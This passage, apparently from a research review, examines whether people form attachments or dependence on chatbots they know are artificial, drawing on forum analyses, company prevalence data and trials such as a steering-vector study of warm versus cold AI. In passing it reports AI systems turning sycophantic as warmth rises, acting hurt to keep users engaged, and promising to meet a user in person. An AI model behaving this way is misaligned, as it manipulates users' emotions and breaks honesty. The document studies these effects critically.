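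The labelling experiments also don't show what happens to people who keep returning by choice. Most participants had no say in whether they talked to an AI or a human. The average effect therefore includes people who would never seek comfort from a chatbot, and the AI label may put them off more than it does the quarter of people in Wenger and colleagues' last study who mostly chose the AI. The effect could also change over time. If the label mainly lowers how close people feel at first, repeated conversations might make up the difference within days. But people might also tire of a chatbot's sympathy once it stops exceeding their expectations.

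## Do people become attached to chatbots they know are artificial?

First conversations are too short to show whether people become attached to a chatbot. Attachment here means a lasting emotional bond with a particular chatbot, so that losing it would hurt. It differs from emotional use, which means turning to a chatbot for comfort, company or personal advice, such as how to patch up a quarrel. People can use ChatGPT this way without being attached to it. Attachment also differs from emotional dependence. Someone who looks forward to an evening chat with the same companion, but can happily miss one, may be attached without being dependent.

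### "I know it's not real"

On Character.AI, people role-play with characters that they or other users have written. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 posts and comments from the app's Reddit forum, from October 2022 to March 2025. One user was upset when a bot promised to come and find them in the real world, and wrote, "I know it's not real, but I kinda wish it was real". Another had made a chatbot of their late girlfriend. They knew it wasn't real and thought making it was probably stupid, but found comfort in pretending she was still there.

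Other forums contain similar accounts. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, quote a married father who had role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app because it was taking up too much of his time and attention, and then felt empty. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, but he insisted the emotions were real. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion colder, the user grieved despite recognising it wasn't human.

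These accounts show that some people bond with a chatbot they know is a machine, but they are less useful for estimating how often this happens. Ma and colleagues found emotional attachment in 19.81% of the posts, which is not the share of users who became attached and is probably too high even as a share of posts. GPT-4o-mini coded the posts, and when the researchers checked 400 of them, it had found emotional outcomes of some kind in 74, but they accepted only 33. If it overcounted attachment by the same proportion throughout, the true share of posts would be closer to 9%.

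The category was also broad. Ma and colleagues defined it as developing an emotional dependency, but their examples include a person who cried when a character said something cruel and another who credited the app with getting them through a dark time. A third example, a student who was failing at school because of the app, comes much closer to dependence. Because all three were counted together, we can't tell how many people had a lasting bond and how many had lost control of their use.

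### Grief after an update

When companies change or withdraw a chatbot that people have grown fond of, researchers can study attachment without asking about it directly. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues that compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, 54,861 in all.

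The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Some users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had turned into someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT posts, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers counted words, so these figures don't measure how many people were clinically unwell.

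People also complain when a company ruins a product they merely like, so negative posts alone are weak evidence of attachment. The same research team tried to separate disappointment from mourning by asking Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app, brand or car. But they expected to mourn the companion more than any of these, and a pet was the only thing they expected to mourn more. This is good evidence that the bond is different from liking a product, although people often predict their own feelings badly.

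How close people feel to a chatbot varies greatly between products. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the research, found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about. This may be because Replika creates closer bonds or because it attracts people who want them. A survey of active users also leaves out people who tried the app, felt no attachment and deleted it.

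Even so, people can react strongly to a general-purpose assistant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, calling GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and its successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users. The paper suggests that grief explains the campaign better than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. But users could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's tone for the conversations they wanted to have without grieving its loss, and their use of the hashtag doesn't show which of them were grieving.

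Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts from five forums about AI companions to study how people make sense of losing a chatbot. They found intense grief mainly among users who described their chatbot in strongly human terms, while users who treated it more like a service complained about faults. However, the researchers judged how human a chatbot seemed to its user partly from relationship language, which overlaps with the language of grief. A user who writes "I'm heartbroken, I guess it's over" could score high on both measures because of that one sentence, so the link may look stronger than it is.

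They also found that many users saw the companion as separate from the company's software. Some said that the platform had damaged or imprisoned a companion who was still there underneath, and tried to move its "essence" to another service by copying over old chats and descriptions of its personality. Users who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to restore the companion. One wrote of doing so again and again while struggling with "the inevitability that it isn't real".

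### What can forum posts show?

People who post about their chatbot are likely to be heavier users than people who don't, and those who don't mind an update have little reason to write about it. De Freitas told Boles that posters might have fewer offline friends, which could partly explain their reaction, although he suspects that the apps' design matters too.

Comparing a forum before and after an update removes some of this bias, since a forum attracts similar people from one month to the next, but it can't remove all of it. Suppose 100 people post in an ordinary month and 13 of them are unhappy. If an update brings in 40 unhappy people who had never posted before, the share of unhappy posters rises from 13% to 38% without anyone in the original group changing their mood. The update would still have upset 40 people, but the change in percentage wouldn't show how the typical user felt.

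Forum posts are also uncertain evidence of what people believe. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examined how Reddit users discuss confiding in chatbots and found that other members sometimes endorsed this kind of support and sometimes challenged it. Someone who expects mockery might add "I know it's not real" to avoid looking foolish. The phrase is also ambiguous. A person may know that a program writes the replies, as the first part of critical distance requires, and still think the program has feelings.

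### How common is it?

Surveys and companies' own data cover far more people than the forums do, but they measure different things.

| What was measured | Who or what was counted | Share | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for personal matters, such as relationship advice or social connection | US adults, 2026 | 27% | Emotional use |
| Using AI companions for emotional or mental health support | US teenagers, 2025 | 12% | Emotional use |
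| Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Users in a week, 2025 | 0.15% | Dependence |
| The same signs | Messages, 2025 | 0.03% | Dependence |
| Severe attachment to Claude | Conversations, 2025 | Between 0.01% and about 0.3% | Attachment |
| Severe reliance on Claude | Conversations, 2025 | Between 0.01% and about 0.3% | Dependence |

Boles reports the first figure from a national poll, and De Freitas cites the second from a survey of 1,060 teenagers. Both are shares of people who do something at least occasionally, so the 27% would include someone who once asked a chatbot about a relationship problem as well as someone who considers a chatbot their romantic partner.

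Emotional use looks much rarer when researchers count conversations rather than users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the vast majority of conversations contained none. The two kinds of evidence are compatible. If a quarter of users had one personal conversation for every hundred about work or homework, only about one conversation in four hundred would be personal.

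The average also obscures a small group of users who routinely have emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues. But among the top tenth of users for each cue, it appeared regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. In the researchers' survey of 4,076 heavy and ordinary voice users, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did were more likely to express affection and seek support in their chats.

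OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The company was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to what this report calls dependence than to attachment. A user who was very fond of ChatGPT but had a full life would not qualify.

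The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that a detector for something so rare will flag many people by mistake. If 1,000 of a million users are dependent, a detector that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag 1,799 people in total. The measured rate would be 0.18%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be dependent. The detector could also miss dependent users, who may spend the week discussing recipes and never mention how much the conversations matter to them.

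Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate attachment and dependence separately in Anthropic's data on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A user who said "I don't know who I am without you" would count as severely attached, and one who couldn't get through the day without Claude would count as severely dependent. Severe attachment and severe dependence each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, appearing in about one in 300.

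These rates don't translate directly into a share of users, since in OpenAI's figures the share of users is five times the share of messages. The bar for "severe" is also high. Sharma and colleagues rated a user who said that Claude understood them better than anyone as only moderately attached, although many people would call that a strong bond. The ratings are approximate too. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but one level separates "moderate" from "severe".

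The figures suggest that occasional emotional use is common, and that roughly one in a thousand to one in several hundred weekly users of a general-purpose chatbot show signs of dependence. The rate of attachment without harm must lie somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it well. These rates are probably much higher on companion apps, whose users come looking for a relationship. They may also have changed, since the company figures predate the current models. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out.

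### Is it really attachment, or addiction?

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than this report has so far. The theory began with infants and the people who care for them, and researchers later extended it to adult relationships. De Freitas argues that bonds with AI companions meet its four established criteria:

- **Seeking closeness.** Users return to the companion daily and try to keep it near.
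- **Distress at separation.** They grieve when it changes or disappears.
- **A safe haven.** They turn to it for comfort when they are upset.
- **A secure base.** Its support gives them the confidence to get on with the rest of their lives.

Sceptics reply that attachment-like behaviour is not necessarily evidence of attachment. *Human-AI attachment* describes researchers who would keep to the classic definition and count a person as attached only if they seek out the AI when upset, suffer significant distress when separated from it, and consistently find safety or comfort in it. Most of the evidence for the separate criteria comes from different groups of people. De Freitas supports the first criterion partly with interviews with 14 Replika users who chatted daily, some before bed or over lunch. But people also check the news before bed, so a routine is evidence of attachment only if users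 turn to the companion particularly when something has gone wrong.

The evidence for distress at separation is the strongest because of the comparison between mourning and disappointment. The safe haven also has some support. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, but talking to a human stranger helped about as much, so this relief doesn't require a bond with anyone in particular. De Freitas concedes that the secure base has the least support. In one six-week study, students who used a wellbeing companion felt more connected to their university than students who didn't, but the study didn't compare the companion with any other kind of support.

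The sceptics' case against "addiction" is stronger. Researchers who use the word usually borrow their criteria from gambling, gaming or internet use: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (they need more and more of it), withdrawal (stopping is distressing) and disruption to ordinary life. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. The student who was failing at school and the user who couldn't stop restoring a companion may well meet some of these criteria, but a post isn't enough to establish that someone has a disorder.

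Questionnaires often blur the distinction as well. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* criticises scales that may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline could score highly on "withdrawal" without feeling any affection for it. Other scales count an emotional bond as dependence without measuring whether it causes problems.

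Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, makes a similar criticism of the whole field, arguing from a review of 51 publications that "attachment", "problematic use" and "dependence" are labels for different processes. Only 22 of the publications reported original data, and Yan rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of these and moderate in the other six. Yan selected and graded the studies alone and doesn't present the review as systematic, so another reviewer might have graded some of them differently.

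Better measures of attachment are starting to appear. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* discusses a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, tested on 1,259 people. The scale distinguishes between feeling close to an AI, using it in place of human contact, and thinking that it deserves respect. The editorial also proposes distinguishing a strong bond from "attachment dysregulation", an inability to adapt when that bond changes, but presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

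The sceptics are right that nobody has shown these bonds to be an addiction, and that few users, if any, have been shown to meet every criterion for attachment in the strict sense. That matters for diagnosis and treatment, but less for the assumption that knowing a chatbot is artificial protects people. Someone who mourns a chatbot they know to be artificial is a counterexample, whatever psychologists call the bond.

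### Social responses without belief

One explanation for these bonds is that social feelings don't depend on what people believe the other party is. This extends the idea behind the "computers are social actors" experiments from politeness to affection. People may automatically feel warmth toward something that remembers their name, asks about their day and sounds pleased to hear from them.

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is artificial. The Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI gave outside testers early access to its more humanlike voice mode before releasing it in 2024. The testers' job was to look for problems, and they would have known as well as almost anyone what they were talking to. They still thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

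If this explanation is right, richer social signals should produce stronger bonds, whatever people believe about the chatbot. The rise in emotional posts after the release of GPT-4o fits this prediction, but the number of ChatGPT users and the range of things they did with it were also changing. Phang and colleagues found that most types of emotional cue appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. However, those users chose whether to speak or type. In the accompanying four-week trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text users showed more emotional cues per message.

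The explanation also doesn't easily account for lasting attachment. An automatic reaction can explain why someone says "I'll miss you" at the end of a session, but months of mourning involve memory and reflection, which give a person many chances to remember that the companion was software. De Freitas suggests that people become more attached to companions because they seem to need care. A chatbot that acts hurt may prompt the same urge to give comfort that a crying child does. That urge could make a bond last, but in his team's experiment on goodbyes, guilt did not explain why people stayed.

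### Caring about a fiction

People weep over characters in novels even though they know the characters are invented. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction. In 1975 Colin Radford asked how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when we know she never existed, and concluded that our reaction is inconsistent. Kendall Walton replied that we pity Anna only within a game of make-believe, since ordinary pity would require believing that someone had suffered. Others, including Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll, think the emotion is genuine, because vividly imagining something is enough to cause it.

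On any of these views, a person can care about a character without holding a false belief. Someone who knowingly pretends that a chatbot loves them would, if asked seriously, say that it doesn't, whereas someone who sincerely attributes a mind to it would say that it does or might. Both could agree that the chatbot is artificial, so neither would learn anything new from an AI label.

Much of what people do on Character.AI looks like pretence. Ma and colleagues describe users who play dragons and ghosts, rewrite a character's replies to suit the story, and complain when it forgets the plot. The rewriting suggests that they don't believe the character has real feelings. One lesbian user said she sometimes romanced male characters because "I'm not my character and it's fun!"

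Other users no longer seem to be pretending. One person in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted to upgrade a companion's memory because it was "something she deeply wants for her own sake". The study's coding can't show how many users think this way, because it relied on names, pronouns and relationship words, and readers also call fictional characters such as Anna Karenina "she".

Pretence also doesn't seem to explain why the married father still felt empty after he had uninstalled the app and ended the game. He may have been grieving for something real, because he had lost a place where he felt peace and freedom, and he didn't need to believe in the knight to miss it. Similarly, one Character.AI user mourned all the stories they had made with a favourite character, which were lost when its creator deleted it. This kind of grief doesn't rest on a mistake that critical distance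 could correct.

### A listener who isn't anyone

The third explanation is that people may open up to a chatbot precisely because they know it isn't human, and grow attached to it through confiding. The Reddit users studied by Huang and colleagues valued chatbots for being available at any time, anonymous and unlikely to judge them, and liked not having to burden anyone. A Character.AI user was happy to finally express emotion to "something that will never tell anyone else". Others said they would die of embarrassment if anyone they knew saw their chats.

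The experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk also suggest that an AI listener feels safer, but whether feeling safe leads people to form a bond is largely untested. A diary is just as private, yet few people become as attached to one as they would to a pet. In the loneliness experiments De Freitas describes, an AI companion helped more than keeping a journal did, mainly because people felt heard. Safety may explain why people start confiding in a chatbot, but the replies seem to be what makes them feel better.

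### How could researchers tell these explanations apart?

All three explanations allow a person to become attached while knowing that a chatbot is artificial, so more posts saying "I know it's not real" won't help choose between them. The explanations differ in what should weaken the bond. Researchers could give people the same companion for several weeks, make random changes to it for some of them, and then withdraw it for a few days to see how much they missed it.

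If social signals drive attachment, users should find it much easier to give up a companion that gives equally thoughtful replies but has no name or voice and never talks about its own feelings. If fiction drives it, the story should matter more than those signals, and users should be no less attached when the app openly presents the companion as a character they are writing together. If feeling safe to confide drives it, users who are told that company staff might read their chats should confide less and miss the companion less.

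People may be embarrassed to admit that they think a chatbot has feelings, so separating pretence from sincere belief needs a different test. Researchers could tell users that their access to a companion will end, then offer to keep it running for a small fee, even though they could never speak to it again. Users who would miss only the comfort or the story would gain nothing by paying, but those who believe the companion has feelings might pay anyway.

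## Does repeated use wear critical distance down?

People might become less wary of a chatbot as it becomes part of their day, or they might see through it once the novelty fades. Testing this requires randomly varying a chatbot's behaviour and following its users for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did both. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how hard it tried to befriend them. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

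### Turning friendliness up and down

Relationship-seeking behaviour is what an AI does to form a personal bond with a user, such as joking, claiming to have feelings, talking about "itself" and taking a personal interest in the user. The simplest way to vary it is to tell the AI in writing to be warm or formal, but this gives researchers only coarse control, and users can undo it by asking the AI to talk differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the numbers inside the model.

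A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model recalculates in turn before the model produces its next word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, with one friendly and one distant reply to the same message in each pair. They then trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. Adding only half of the vector has a milder effect.

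The trial used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. Random assignment determined each person's setting, whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or debated UK policy, and whether the AI had a record of their earlier chats.

In a preliminary test with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily friendlier as the setting rose, and its replies stayed coherent. But raising the setting also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5 on a standard test. The trial used a narrower range of settings, but the AI probably still agreed with people more at the friendlier ones, which may explain some of their effects.

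### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 | The warm AI's lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22, not significant | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 | Fell with both, faster with the warm AI |
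| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.04 | Rose with both, slightly faster with the warm AI |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | No significant change after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Compared before and after the month |
| Belief that AI is conscious and has feelings | +4.93 | Asked only at the end |

People found the warm AI slightly less engaging with each session and the cold one gradually more engaging. The cold AI's gain accounts for slightly more than half of how much the gap between them narrowed. This suggests that some of a friendly chatbot's appeal is novelty, and that experience can restore a little critical distance. The warm AI was still more engaging after 20 sessions.

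Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose instead, by an average of 1.92 points a week across all settings. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI altogether, so it may not be evidence of a steadily growing bond. They were also about to lose a paid task that 93.2% said they had enjoyed, which could explain some of the final rise. It doesn't explain the 6.04-point difference between the warm and cold settings, since everyone was paid.

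The researchers also told people that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% did it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had met the AI only once. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and they also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest AI.

The biggest difference in the table was in whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool. Most placed it nearer to "tool", but those who had the warm version did so much less firmly. This difference was already present when the researchers first asked, at the end of the first week, and it did not grow significantly afterwards. The AI's manner therefore seems to have mattered more than how many weeks people used it.

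Beliefs about consciousness may depend more on repetition. The researchers asked whether AI systems in general are conscious, aware of their own existence, or able to feel emotions, pleasure and pain. People who talked with a warm AI for four weeks scored 4.93 points higher on these questions than people who talked with a cold one. Among people who had a single session, the difference a month later was 0.88 points, which was not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to all of them, but the effect of a single session might also have faded within the month. Most people still believed AI is not conscious, but the shift suggests that repeated use can change what people think an AI is, even though they know they are talking to one.

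Users also misjudged what the AI could do. Even when the AI had no record of earlier chats, people who used the warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. Giving the AI a memory had little effect on attachment.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at +0.5, the milder of the two warm settings. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at +1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that gushes or invents a childhood may remind people that they are talking to a machine. If so, moderate warmth might be harder to guard against because it doesn't seem strange.

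None of this made people feel better in a lasting way. The warm AI lifted their mood slightly more than the cold one immediately after a chat, but that benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out an average benefit or harm that would count as even small by the usual convention, but they provide little evidence about the effect on a few especially vulnerable people.

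### Wanting more while liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern in individual users. They estimated each person's trend in liking from ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and their trend in wanting from the weekly question about sadness. Then they grouped people by whether each trend rose or fell.

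| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. But random variation alone could produce a figure this high. If both trends were pure noise, each as likely to rise as to fall, a quarter of people would land in that group. In fact, wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% would show both (0.682 × 0.411). The real figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. Some of the 23% may well have been becoming dependent, but the percentage is no evidence of it. The sorting also ignored the size of the changes, so tiny changes counted as much as large ones.

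Comparing the warm and cold settings is more informative, because noise should affect both groups equally. The odds of showing the pattern were 1.28 times as high with a warm AI. To see what that means, suppose that 21% of people with a cold AI show it:

1. The odds are 21 to 79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with a warm AI.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a probability of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
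4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, which is one extra case for every 23 people (1 ÷ 0.044).

Kirk and colleagues report this figure as the "number needed to harm", but it is quite uncertain. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and its result (p = 0.025) implies a conventional 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.0 to 1.6. With the same 21% baseline, the true figure could be anything from one extra case in about 11 people to almost none. The evidence is stronger for people who had a warm AI and talked to it about their feelings. They had one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who debated policy with a cold AI (odds ratio 1.70, p = 0.002).

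"Harm" is also a strong word for the pattern, because people can show it without losing sleep, neglecting friends or struggling to stop. People can also find a routine hard to give up even when they feel no bond. De Freitas describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

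### Whom people turn to afterwards

Repeated use could also change where people look for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined this in the ChatGPT trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of emotional use and also measured loneliness. Participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

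| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of daily use had almost no effect on whether people preferred an AI or a human listener when they kept to non-personal topics. When they talked about their lives, interest in an AI listener rose by 11.6 points and interest in a human one fell by 10.3. The rise was almost as large among people who could talk about anything, even though only 9.6% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support. It may not take many personal conversations to shift these preferences.

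The table also shows that the groups differed before the trial began, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups of about 330. Uneven dropout may explain it. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but could analyse only 981, mostly because the others missed surveys or daily tasks. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to drop out if they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but the groups may have differed in other ways too.

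The same paper reports two experiments in which people first chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then had a five-minute text chat with one or the other, assigned at random. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI's support got clearly higher ratings than the human's only among people who had chosen an AI. In an automated check, the AI's replies were equally empathic whichever partner people had chosen, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

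Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences steer later choices. But the published group sizes suggest that five minutes with an AI barely changed people's preferences, since about 68% of that group had wanted an AI to begin with. Among those who talked to a human, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. They had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected. Talking to a person can evidently draw people back toward human support, perhaps more strongly than a short chat with an AI draws them away.

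Both the trial and the experiments measured what people said they would do. Someone who becomes more willing to confide in an AI may still call a friend when something goes wrong.

### Can dependence grow out of routine use?

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people don't set out to get emotional support from an AI. They compare the process to making a friend at work. Someone asks ChatGPT to help write a tense email and mentions how angry they are with a colleague, and ChatGPT replies with sympathy. The exchange goes better than expected, so the person is more likely to confide again. Human support starts to seem less convenient, since friends are sometimes asleep, busy or in a bad mood.

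If this is right, critical distance has an obvious weak point in people who start using a chatbot for tasks like writing an email. They had no reason to think about the emotional risks, whereas someone who downloads a companion app has at least decided to try one and may have considered them.

The evidence supports the first steps of this argument better than the last. In the ChatGPT trial, results from the open-ended group show that ordinary use can change preferences once it turns personal, while those from the non-personal group suggest that ordinary use alone isn't enough. Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about AI companions, where many users had not been looking for one. But forum posts don't reveal how many other people vented about a colleague once and then went back to using a chatbot for tasks such as writing emails. Greater willingness to confide in an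 AI also falls far short of dependence.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) measured dependence directly in an earlier five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. They asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress, relationships and health, while another 60 used technology as usual. Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. These percentages look large partly because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase. Even so, 40.4% of the first group agreed at the end that they felt attached to their AI, and one participant "cried saying goodbye" to ChatGPT.

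Measured dependence did not rise faster in the group that confided in an AI (the difference between groups was −0.7 percentage points, 95% interval −11.7 to 10.3). At the end, about 15% of each group had at least one symptom, such as losing control over their use. The result fits the distinction between attachment and dependence, but the study was small, about a quarter of participants dropped out, and five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop.

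In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the same people a year later about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. People who had been more strongly motivated to use AI a year earlier, for whatever reason, reported more problematic use. What they used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Even among people who had wanted practical help, using AI to manage feelings and difficulties explained almost all of the link.

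This is what the argument about routine use predicts, but the study can't confirm it. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so some people may already have had the problem when the year began. They asked about emotional use in the same survey, so it's unclear whether emotional or problematic use came first. The questionnaire they adapted also counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom of problematic use, so some of the link between the two may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

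### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used the companion app Character.AI and heard from 439 of them again about 12 months later.

Intense use tended to persist and to become more personal. People whose chats were a bigger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely, a year later, to use chatbots heavily, to use them for companionship and to confide in them, even after accounting for how much they had done each before. Using the app mainly for companionship also predicted more intense use later. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

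But 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped. Those who had mainly wanted companionship were no less likely to stop than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companionship traps people.

The links with wellbeing were very weak. Engagement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, but Zhang and colleagues found an indirect link. People who were more engaged at the start tended to stay more engaged, and those who were more engaged at the end had slightly lower wellbeing. For someone one standard deviation above average in engagement, this means wellbeing lower by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

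The researchers suggest that chatbots replace time with other people. Heavier users reported spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so people may equally have turned to chatbots because they had nobody to see.

The loss of 62.9% of the participants makes these findings less certain. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. Roughly nine in ten of the rest replied. The people who returned had been lighter users at the start and had lower wellbeing than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results for each person's estimated likelihood of returning, but this can't correct for things they didn't measure. The missing heavy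 users might include both people who lost control of their use and people who lost interest within a month.

### Is distance a trait of the user?

Some of a person's distance seems to carry over from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of Replika and Character.AI to talk once a week to a chatbot with no name or personality. People who saw their own companion as more of a social being tended to see the new chatbot that way too.

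Their reactions changed over the four weeks. In the first week, they rated their attachment to the new chatbot 0.30 points lower than their attachment to their own companion, on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to 0.79 in the second week, then shrank to 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. Most of the other measures followed a similar pattern. Perhaps people expected something like their own companion, were disappointed, and then warmed to the new chatbot. But only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and the gap may have shrunk because those who never warmed to the new chatbot left first. The carry-over also doesn't prove that distance is a fixed trait, because these users may have learned to treat chatbots as companions by spending months with one.

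Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned participants to different AIs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, yet people given a warm one were sadder when the conversations ended, saw it as more of a friend, and were more willing to believe that AI has feelings. The AI's behaviour must have caused those differences, so users' critical distance depends partly on the system. However, the trial used one fairly old model and short, paid conversations, so the size of the effect may differ in everyday use.

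Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by about one point a year. The typical 2025 model matched a relationship-seeking setting of about +0.3 in their trial, not far below the +0.5 at which attachment peaked.

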